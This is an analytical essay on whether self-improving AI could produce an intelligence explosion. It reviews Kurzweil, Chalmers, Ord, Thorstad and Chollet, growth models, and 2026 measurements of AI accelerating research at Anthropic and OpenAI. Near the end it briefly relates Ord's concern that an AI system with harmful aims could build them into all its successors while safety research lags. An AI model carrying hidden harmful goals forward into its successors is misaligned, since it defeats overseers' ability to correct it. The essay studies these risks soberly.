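The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a more basic criticism of the charts in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He pointed out that an exponential curve on an ordinary chart looks nearly vertical at its right-hand edge, whatever date the chart ends on. If something doubles every year, about half of its total growth has always happened in the last year. Extending the chart by ten years makes the part that had looked steep look flat, and the curve now looks steep at the new right-hand edge.

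Kelly thought Kurzweil's chart of milestones had a similar fault. Both of its axes are logarithmic, and time runs backwards from the present, so the line always seems to be heading for "now". The blogger Kevin Drum had extended it to the present day, and it seemed to show the singularity already happening. Kelly imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing the same chart in 1800 and reaching the same conclusion about his own time. (Franklin died in 1790, but the point survives.)

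According to Fisher and Severini, the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on how fast coal extraction was doubling. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that exponential growth is smooth and that no point on the curve is mathematically special. He said his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see, and had nothing to do with infinity. He also rejected Drum's extension of the chart, saying that a straight line can be extended into the future only if time is on a linear scale, and that he had meant the chart to show only past acceleration.

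His best reply was that the same growth curve has greater consequences once the technology is large compared with the society around it. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million nodes, and the effects were enormous.

I think this reply works, but it means the curve can't be used to date the singularity. For that, Kurzweil needs a threshold from outside the curve, such as the computing power and software needed to match a brain. The blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account paying 1% interest, which grows exponentially without ever causing a "wealth explosion". The growth rate and what the owner can buy with the balance both matter.

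Kelly's argument also has a limit. It shows that a smooth trend contains no special date, but not that nothing abrupt will happen. Water, for example, warms smoothly until it boils. In a 2026 discussion of his essay, Kelly accepted a reader's objection along these lines and admitted that he had conflated the two ideas. He now thought a sudden transition of this kind could come "any day now", long before the singularity.

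### Allen and the complexity brake

If the threshold is a machine that matches the brain, Kurzweil's argument must account for software as well as hardware. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the software part of his argument in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reasoned that researchers would need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. Allen thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 because it would require a massive acceleration in scientific progress.

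The reason was what he and Greaves called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation. Even a full map would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their comparison with birds, in which you can't simulate a bird's flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy because you also need to know how everything works together.

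In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and didn't address the arguments in the book. One of those arguments is that specialists suffer from "scientist's pessimism". According to Kurzweil, biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many expected the whole job to take a century. But if output doubles every year from that start, the job takes about thirteen years, and the project's goal was fifteen.

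The genome project is a good example of experts underestimating exponential growth, but a poor model for understanding the brain. The biochemists knew how many letters they had to read and could tell when they had finished. Nobody knows how many discoveries are needed to get from a brain scan to a theory of how the brain thinks, and doubling the resolution of the scans won't necessarily halve the number that remain.

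Kurzweil had given a stronger argument in his reply to Kelly. He argued that the design of the brain has to fit in the genome, which he put at 30 to 100 million bytes once compressed. He concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain. This suggests that the basic design is not hopelessly large, but even a short design can be very hard to understand. The genome also needs a living cell and a body to build a brain, and it doesn't contain what the brain learns afterwards.

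Kelly had a related worry, that a mind might be clever enough to imagine a greater intelligence but not to build one. A chimp is far more intelligent than an ant, but it can't make anything more intelligent than itself. Kurzweil answered that chimps lack the hands and brains to create technology, and that humans had already modelled parts of their own brains. Those models are some evidence that people can understand parts of the brain, but they don't show whether people can build a mind more intelligent than their own.

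Language models have since changed this debate. They are closer to Allen's third option, building something from scratch, and developers gave them broad abilities without first understanding human thought. The complexity brake may well have slowed neuroscience, but it held AI back less. Allen was right that faster hardware wouldn't be enough without new software, but both he and Kurzweil expected the study of the brain to contribute more to that software than it has so far.

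### Quiggin on the demand for computing

Even if computing power grows as Kurzweil expects, it may not transform everything else. Quiggin raised this point in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005) and again in his draft review a week later. He thought the appeal to Moore's law was the only part of Kurzweil's book worth taking seriously. If computing power doubles every two years, it improves a thousandfold over twenty years, and he saw two very different possible outcomes.

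In the first case, computers keep doing mostly what they did in 2005, but faster and at almost no cost. Computing then contributes less and less to economic growth, and the rest of the economy carries on as usual. In the second, digital technology keeps taking over new activities, as it had already done with photography and music, and each one starts to improve at the pace of computing. In communications, Quiggin's example, productivity had grown by 4 or 5% a year for decades, but around 1990 the rate of progress jumped to 70% a year for anything that could be digitised. A few years of growth like that across the whole economy "would make most current economic calculations irrelevant".

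Which case applies depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Total spending rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one. With Quiggin's thousandfold drop in price and everything else constant, spending on computing would rise about fourfold at an elasticity of 1.2 and fall to about a quarter at 0.8. Only a value very close to one would keep the economy growing at its familiar rate of about 3% a year, which is why he called it a knife-edge.

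In 2005 he thought the elasticity was a bit above one. He also thought it might stay close to one because, on many problems such as weather forecasting, each further improvement of the same size may require multiplying the computing power. Vinge's Murphy's Counterpoint describes much the same relationship.

Kurzweil's own equations also depend on demand. They produce double exponential growth only if the resources devoted to computing keep growing exponentially. If demand is weak, people spend less on computing as it gets cheaper, and the second level of growth fades. Kurzweil assumes that better value attracts more investment, but this is true only while people keep finding valuable new uses for the extra computing power.

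Speed per dollar can also overstate how much faster useful work gets done. Robb Lutton, a reader whose company sold image-processing software to printers, commented on Quiggin's first post that their work had roughly doubled in speed every decade, because memory and disks improved much more slowly than processors. This is one man's experience with one kind of software, but slow steps limit the speed of any task once its fast steps take almost no time.

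Quiggin remained unconvinced that the singularity was near, but he did not rule out an economic boom driven by computing and thought even a small chance of one was worth planning for. Quiggin (2026) republished the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* because he thought it already contained the analysis needed for the current debate about AI and economic growth. The 2026 article's subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. His argument is better at showing why powerful computers might leave much of the economy unchanged than at showing that superhuman AI is distant, because machines could in principle improve one another within a small part of the economy while shopping and commuting stayed much the same.

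### Merging with machines or being succeeded by them

Close links between people and computers are central to Kurzweil's account, whereas Vinge saw them as only one of several routes to minds that would far surpass those of humans. Kurzweil expects billions of microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels to extend human thought, until there is no clear distinction between human and machine. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that people will become funnier, sexier and better at music.

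Kurzweil expects the machines that have read everything to be part of people, so people themselves would benefit from access to all knowledge, rather than another kind of mind as in Vinge's version. This explains why Kurzweil is less worried than Vinge about predicting what comes after the singularity. He thinks people can already say meaningful things about it, and that enhanced people will understand far more.

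His own figures make the merger look rather one-sided, though. He says that biological intelligence is effectively fixed, while the machine part will at least double in power every year. If the two parts of a person's mind start out equal, the biological part will be about a thousandth of the whole after ten years and about a millionth after twenty. Kurzweil still calls the result human because it grew out of human civilisation, but Vinge could fairly call it a successor.

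People who refuse enhancement would be in much the same position under either account. Kurzweil expects the superhuman intelligences to look after them like devoted servants, using only a "trivial portion" of their intellectual power, and to respect their biological heritage. The law of accelerating returns is a claim about how fast machines will improve, so it doesn't imply that they will want to do any of this.

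## Whether self-improving machines would produce an intelligence explosion

Kurzweil's argument requires machines to take over research before humans reach their limit, and Vinge's requires them to speed it up dramatically soon afterwards. Both rely on Good's claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Good defended this claim in only a few sentences. Whether he was right depends on how much each machine improves on its designer and how long each round of design takes.

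### Good's argument, premise by premise

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument so that critics have to say which part they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

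1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two. He adds "absent defeaters" to every line, meaning unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people could eventually imitate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise requires that AI be made by a method people can keep improving. Ordinary reproduction isn't such a method, because it produces human-level intelligence but doing it better doesn't produce greater intelligence. Programs and learning algorithms can usually be improved.

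Good's own idea is in the third premise. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designers and also 10% better at designing intelligent machines. It can then build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. If every later machine does the same, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. This assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

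He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument because the gains could shrink instead. If a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines can go on designing successors forever without exceeding the original designers by more than about 21%. The thesis doesn't have to hold for all machines or without limit, since one family of designs that kept up the gains for a hundred generations or so would be enough.

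Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he still found the thesis plausible. He argued that even among humans, small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. For example, Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticizes this example on three grounds. It comes from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. It also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. And nothing shows that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small.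 These criticisms are sound, and they leave very little direct evidence for the proportionality thesis.

Chalmers can avoid depending on a single quantity called intelligence. The self-improvement loop only needs some ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as skill at programming. Gains in that ability must then also improve the abilities people care about, such as doing science or winning wars. This connection could fail too, since a line of machines might become exceptional programmers but remain mediocre at judging which of two contradictory historical documents is genuine.

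### What the growth equation says

Chalmers's argument counts generations, so it says little about dates. The usual way to add time is an equation in which progress depends on current capability:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is some measure of the machines' capability, k sets the pace, and r sets how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Doubling A multiplies the speed of progress by 2^r. The table starts from A = 1 with k = 1 a year.

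| r | Type of growth | Each doubling compared with the last | A after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Linear | Takes twice as long | 11 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | Takes about 1.4 times as long | 36 |
| 1 | Exponential | Takes the same time | About 22,000 |
| 1.1 | Hyperbolic | Takes about 7% less time | Infinite at year ten |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | Takes half the time | Infinite at year one |

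Below r = 1, growth continues but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Above it, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. That produces a mathematical singularity at

t* = 1/[(r − 1)kA₀^(r−1)],

where A₀ is the starting value. The border at r = 1 is sharp on paper, but a system slightly above it may look ordinary for a long time. With r = 1.01, the infinity is a century away.

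The equation also assumes that each tiny gain in A speeds up progress at once, as if a company could use one-thousandth of a better model to build the next thousandth. In practice, developers have to finish a model, a chip or a piece of software before it can help them with the next one.

This delay makes a surprising difference. Take r = 2 and k = 1, where the equation reaches infinity after one year, and let the gains arrive in fixed steps of a tenth of a year:

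A(next) = A + 0.1 × A².

A goes from 1 to 1.1, then 1.22, then 1.37, and reaches only about 6.1 after ten steps, when the year is up. It does not become infinite at year one or any later date, because any fixed period contains a finite number of steps and each step adds a finite amount. But it still grows very quickly, passing 16,000 at the fifteenth step and 26 million at the sixteenth.

### Why the time per round matters

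Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, worked out exactly when growth in steps can still reach infinity. Ord, a researcher at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, writes Tₙ for the generation time of the nth round and ΔAₙ for the capability gained in it. His theorem says that A has a mathematical singularity if, and only if, both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
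- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound.

He names the condition on time after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve fitting infinitely many steps into a finite journey. Even if the rounds keep getting shorter, their total time can grow without limit. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the first thousand take about 7.5 years and the first million about 14, and the total eventually passes any number of years. But if they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they all finish within two years.

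Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord describes a machine whose nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. It improves extremely fast but never reaches infinity. A machine whose nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A does reach infinity, after about 100.6 years. A year before that, A is still only about 460, although the machine has already completed around 10²⁰⁰ rounds, which no physical machine could do.

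A more intuitive example comes from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 considered what would happen if AI systems did the research behind faster computers. Suppose each doubling of computer speed takes two years of the researchers' own working time. When the researchers are programs, every doubling also makes them think twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes half a year, and so on:

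2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After four years, the researchers would be infinitely fast. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion because the machines don't have to become more intelligent. If each round also made them 10% more intelligent, their intelligence would become infinite at the same moment.

Suppose no round can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make a batch of chips. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so the machines are 32 times as fast after 46.5 months. Without the limit, the sixth would take about three weeks, but it and every later doubling take a month each. At the four-year mark, where Solomonoff's sum reaches infinity, the machines are 64 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed doubles every month, which is ordinary exponential growth. A year later they are about 260,000 times as fast as at the start.

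Ord thinks a floor of this kind is very likely. Hardware loops can take decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. A program can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but the gains will probably run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

He therefore expects an explosion, if there is one, to go through several phases. At first, human researchers produce exponential progress at their own pace. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement takes less time, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, it levels off as the machines approach some limit.

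Rising growth rates therefore don't show that a measure will become infinite at some date. If a measure of AI capability grew at a rate of 10% a month, then 20%, then 30%, and so on, it would rise about 1,300-fold in a year and still be finite at every later date. Ord suggests asking AI companies to report their generation times, because the sign to watch for is a shrinking generation time.

### Diminishing returns and the history of Moore's law

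The examples so far assume that each round achieves as much as the last. That may be too generous, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The fish near the surface bite quickly, and those left are deeper and more cautious.

The economist Charles Jones built this effect into a model of research in 1995. As Ord presents it, the central equation is

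dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplication, since twice as many people working at the same time usually get less than twice as much done. The exponent β is above 0 and represents fishing-out, meaning that each percentage gain in knowledge gets harder as discoveries accumulate. With a fixed number of researchers, knowledge grows more slowly than exponentially, so exponential growth requires ever more researchers. If their number rises by 4% a year, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, knowledge grows by 2% a year.

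When AI does the research, the researchers come out of the same process as the discoveries. Let C be the amount of computing power and A the efficiency of the AI software, so that twice the efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Then L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

This is the earlier growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A doubles the research staff, which multiplies their output by 2^λ, while fishing-out cuts progress by a factor of 2^β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β, which makes r greater than 1. With λ = 0.6, for example, r is 1.2 if β is 0.4 but only 0.8 if β is 0.8.

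The fact that good ideas get harder to find doesn't settle whether self-improving machines would produce an intelligence explosion, because the machines' research capacity may grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

Thorstad's main evidence on this point comes from the chip industry. He cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues studied the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the pace of Moore's law. They found that it grew by about 7% a year between 1971 and 2014, to about eighteen times its original level.

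Thorstad uses this finding against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the best-known modern case for an intelligence explosion. Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. If a machine does its own design work, its optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. Its intelligence would then grow exponentially if recalcitrance stayed constant. Bostrom also considered a case in which recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which gives r = 2 and a singularity. He supported this case with a rough appeal to Moore's law, assuming that capacity had kept doubling while effort stayed about constant.

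Thorstad is right that the effort was not constant, but correcting that mistake changes the result less than he suggests. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold over those 43 years, while the effort grew eighteenfold. In Jones's model, these figures make β about a fifth of λ. If λ is 1, r is about 1.8, and if λ is 0.5, r is about 1.4. Both values meet the model's condition for an intelligence explosion, although Thorstad cites this history as evidence against one.

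That calculation is about chips, and it assumes that chip progress needs only AI labour, but the industry also has to build factories, which takes years and costs billions. The result does not apply directly to AI software, where r has to be measured separately. The calculation also treats A as the speed or number of the machines. Ord points out that models of this kind describe an "efficiency explosion" and do not model the growth of intelligence itself. He adds that they may still give a lower bound, because the machines could also put some of their effort into becoming more intelligent.

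### Does more computing power make machines more intelligent?

Thorstad's case is strongest on this point. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, yet hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that computing power had grown exponentially in each field while performance had grown only linearly. Vinge had imagined much the same relationship in Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law.

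A good reply is that whether progress is "linear" often depends on the scale. Researchers measure chess programs by Elo rating, which Ord notes is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. Every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by about ten. A program that gains 400 points per decade therefore improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent, and both descriptions are equally valid. The reply works less well for weather forecasts, because people want a few more days of reliable prediction, and each extra day may require far more computing than the last.

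Ord also shows that switching to a logarithmic scale can't remove a genuine singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. The scale does matter once the generation time has reached its minimum. In the Solomonoff example, the machines then double their speed every month. If intelligence depends on the logarithm of speed, it rises as much each month as it did in the whole of the first two years. That is 24 times as fast, but the rate no longer increases.

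### Evidence, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad first argues that proponents of a singularity need unusually good evidence. A singularity requires very fast growth that continues until machines are hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as humans, which he thinks is unlikely in advance. Growth rates observed today can't provide that evidence, because growth can level off, as Modis warned. In 1960, for example, von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a hyperbolic curve that went to infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

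Accelerating growth has at least one real precedent in the human population, though it took place over thousands of centuries. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, as Ord recounts. More people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. This loop produced faster-than-exponential growth until greater wealth stopped leading to larger families. AI research doesn't have that limit, since a company with better AI can run more of it whenever it has the computers.

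How extraordinary the claim is also depends on how fast intelligence is supposed to grow. Thorstad argues mainly against scenarios like Bostrom's, in which superintelligence arrives within minutes or at most years. He notes that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which he considers too slow for an explosion. But Chalmers requires only that superintelligence arrive within decades of AI+, so that rate would be fast enough for him.

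Thorstad argues that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the remaining tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. An AI company might automate coding and planning and still have to wait for chips, electricity or the result of a long training run.

MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) gives the best answer, which is that intelligent agents look for ways around a bottleneck. The world economy has kept growing since 1200 despite many shortages. Its rough guess is that progress might become 50 times as fast if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but couldn't run new physical experiments. That guess already allows for a heavy loss to bottlenecks, and Thorstad's own example permits a tenfold increase. His arithmetic is a good argument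 against a singularity reached in a weekend, but a much weaker one against AI progress becoming several times as fast as it is now.

Physical limits could also slow self-improvement. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers can't keep shrinking them for much longer. Chalmers accepts that physics sets a limit on intelligence but sees little reason to think that humans are close to it. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently produced the most intelligent kind of brain that physics allows. But getting past the limits of today's chips might require a new technology that takes decades to develop.

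### Chollet on environment and culture

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued that intelligence develops from a brain, a body, an environment and a culture together. He concluded that improving only the brain would soon stop helping, and compared it to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt without changing anything else.

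Chollet supported this with examples. A human brain put into an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company don't develop ordinary human abilities. People with exceptionally high IQs seldom solve the world's major problems or gain exceptional power over their surroundings. He concluded that the limit for most people is what their circumstances offer.

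*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence, the mental capacity of an individual, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with tools and other technology. A talented hunter ten thousand years ago and an engineer today may have much the same brain, but the engineer has far more techne to draw on.

MIRI answered Chollet almost paragraph by paragraph. Its best argument is that differences between humans are a poor guide to what intelligence can achieve, because all human brains are very similar. The most intelligent chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't show that no animal could. MIRI also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In three days it surpassed all the knowledge of Go that humans had built up over many generations of players and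 books.

The Go example is impressive but applies more narrowly than MIRI suggests. The rules of Go are complete, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly and always determine who has won. A program can't discover how a new drug affects the liver by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a machine can do without human culture where it can check its own results, but weak evidence that it can do so elsewhere.

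Chollet also argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. MIRI replied that the real world contains only a small and very orderly part of those problems, and illustrated this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

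(M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a probability of about 67% that the next flip will be heads. It works equally well for coins biased towards heads or tails, and loses very little accuracy if the coin is fair. It would fail in a world where the past had nothing to do with the future, but we don't live in such a world. In the same way, human intelligence is general enough to have worked on the Moon, although evolution had never prepared it for that. This reply seems decisive against the argument from the theorem, but it doesn't address Chollet's point about culture.

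Chollet's most interesting claim is that civilisation, not any individual, builds AI. If it took billions of people, centuries of work and a huge stock of books and tools to produce the first superhuman AI, we shouldn't expect that AI to build a better one by itself. MIRI asked why a machine with a larger and faster brain, possibly specialised in programming, couldn't get more done than civilisation. It cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together online. People evidently don't combine their thinking very efficiently. But chess may exaggerate this, because thousands of people can divide up the work of designing a chip much more easily than the choice of a single move.

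Chollet says an isolated brain, such as that of a clever child raised in the jungle, lacks books, mathematics, science and the internet. A machine with access to all recorded human information would start with most of what culture can pass on in writing, so this part of his argument supports the importance of these records. The machine would still lack tacit knowledge and anything that only a new experiment can reveal.

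Bostrom suggested that an AI system might improve very quickly by taking in an enormous body of text, such as the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad doubts this because the library is already part of humanity's shared knowledge, which has "only taken us so far". That is true of humanity as a group, but it leaves open what a single reader of the whole library might find.

Finally, Chollet argued that civilisation has long been improving itself, with steady, roughly linear progress. In his view, physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. MIRI objected that the world economy has plainly grown exponentially, but broadly agreed with him about recent science. It blamed science's steady pace on bureaucracy and on the need for every new scientist to learn everything from the beginning. Jones's model suggests another explanation. Human scientists don't multiply every time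 they make a discovery, so they have no equally direct way to overcome fishing-out. AI researchers might multiply in this way, in which case the steady pace of human science would be a poor guide to theirs.

### Why a finite rise could matter as much as an infinite one

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A critic who shows that growth must stop somewhere has not shown that it will be slow or stop soon. MIRI calls the mistake of assuming otherwise "bounded, therefore harmless" and gives the example of a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but would still kill anyone in a fireproof suit.

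An infinite result can even matter less than a finite one. Suppose engineers measure a system by how long it works on average before it makes a mistake. If it becomes perfectly reliable, that number goes to infinity, though its success rate has only risen from nearly 100% to 100%. Ord makes the same point about the "time horizon" used by the testing organisation METR, a measure of how long a task an AI system can complete. An infinite time horizon on routine computer work wouldn't make a system as creative as a person, or as quick to learn from a few examples.

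Even a modest, finite speed-up could have large consequences. If AI made AI research ten times as fast, and nothing else changed, each year would bring ten years of progress at the human pace. A company three months ahead of a rival would be ahead by two and a half years of ordinary progress. Ord worries that safety research and society's understanding of the new systems might not speed up as much. Each new model would also be a larger jump from the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems. And if one system had harmful aims, it could build them into all of its successors.

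The effects of an intelligence explosion would depend on how far it went as well as how fast. Ord lists several limits that might stop it well short of anything godlike, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. Six months of progress at ten times the normal rate would deliver five years of advances, which society could probably absorb, if uncomfortably. Ten years at that rate would deliver a century of advances. Thorstad argues that slower growth would give rival projects time to catch up and everyone else more time to react. The speed and duration of growth therefore matter whether or not it could ever become infinite.

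## How far AI is speeding up AI research so far

By late 2026, AI systems were doing much of the daily work at the companies that build them, but that alone doesn't amount to an intelligence explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that greater AI participation in research doesn't demonstrate a sustained feedback process, in which each improvement increases the capacity to make the next one. Most published figures cover things that are easier to measure, such as how much work AI does, how productive people feel, or how quickly benchmark scores are rising.

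### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed figures on how far AI is speeding up AI research. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, collected them in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. This figure doesn't show who decides what the code should do or whether it was worth writing.

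Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to measure how far AI is speeding up AI research by rating research and engineering work on six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work is at or above the level called "AI collaborates", where AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) do large pieces under close human direction. The share that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic noted in its September post on the index that its own models made the ratings, so a change in how the models rate autonomy could look like a change in the work.

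An August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers gives a rough baseline from a year earlier. The engineers could fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). The survey and the index measure different things, so the two percentages don't give a growth rate.

OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A success rate for the intern therefore partly reflects human help.

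By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, according to Pistillo and colleagues. This measures effort put in, and a day of agent effort may be worth much more or less than a researcher's day. They also cite an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. Waiting for people is evidently one of the slow steps, so removing it could speed up the work considerably, provided the agents don't need the help.

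### Why METR's time horizons no longer settle much

METR's time horizon measures what models can do alone. METR estimates how long each task in a set takes a skilled person, then works out how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It was about three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. It was 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Recent estimates put the doubling time at around four months.

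The same model's horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes. This gap matters because research often depends on long chains of steps. If an agent gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a ten-step project without a mistake about 11% of the time. At 50% per step, it does so about once in a thousand attempts. A person who catches errors along the way can therefore make the agent far more useful than it would be alone.

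METR can no longer measure the time horizons of the most capable models well. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, it needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the estimate was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. In May 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements beyond that length were unreliable with its current tasks. The measured horizons therefore wouldn't show whether the newest models are well ahead of the old trend or somewhat behind it.

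### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

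METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the result that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

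The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its analysis, and was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, had not caused the acceleration in scores. It guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If the pace rose by 90% and AI caused 80% of that increase, the other factors alone would have raised the pace by about 18%.

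Staff reported much larger gains for themselves. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

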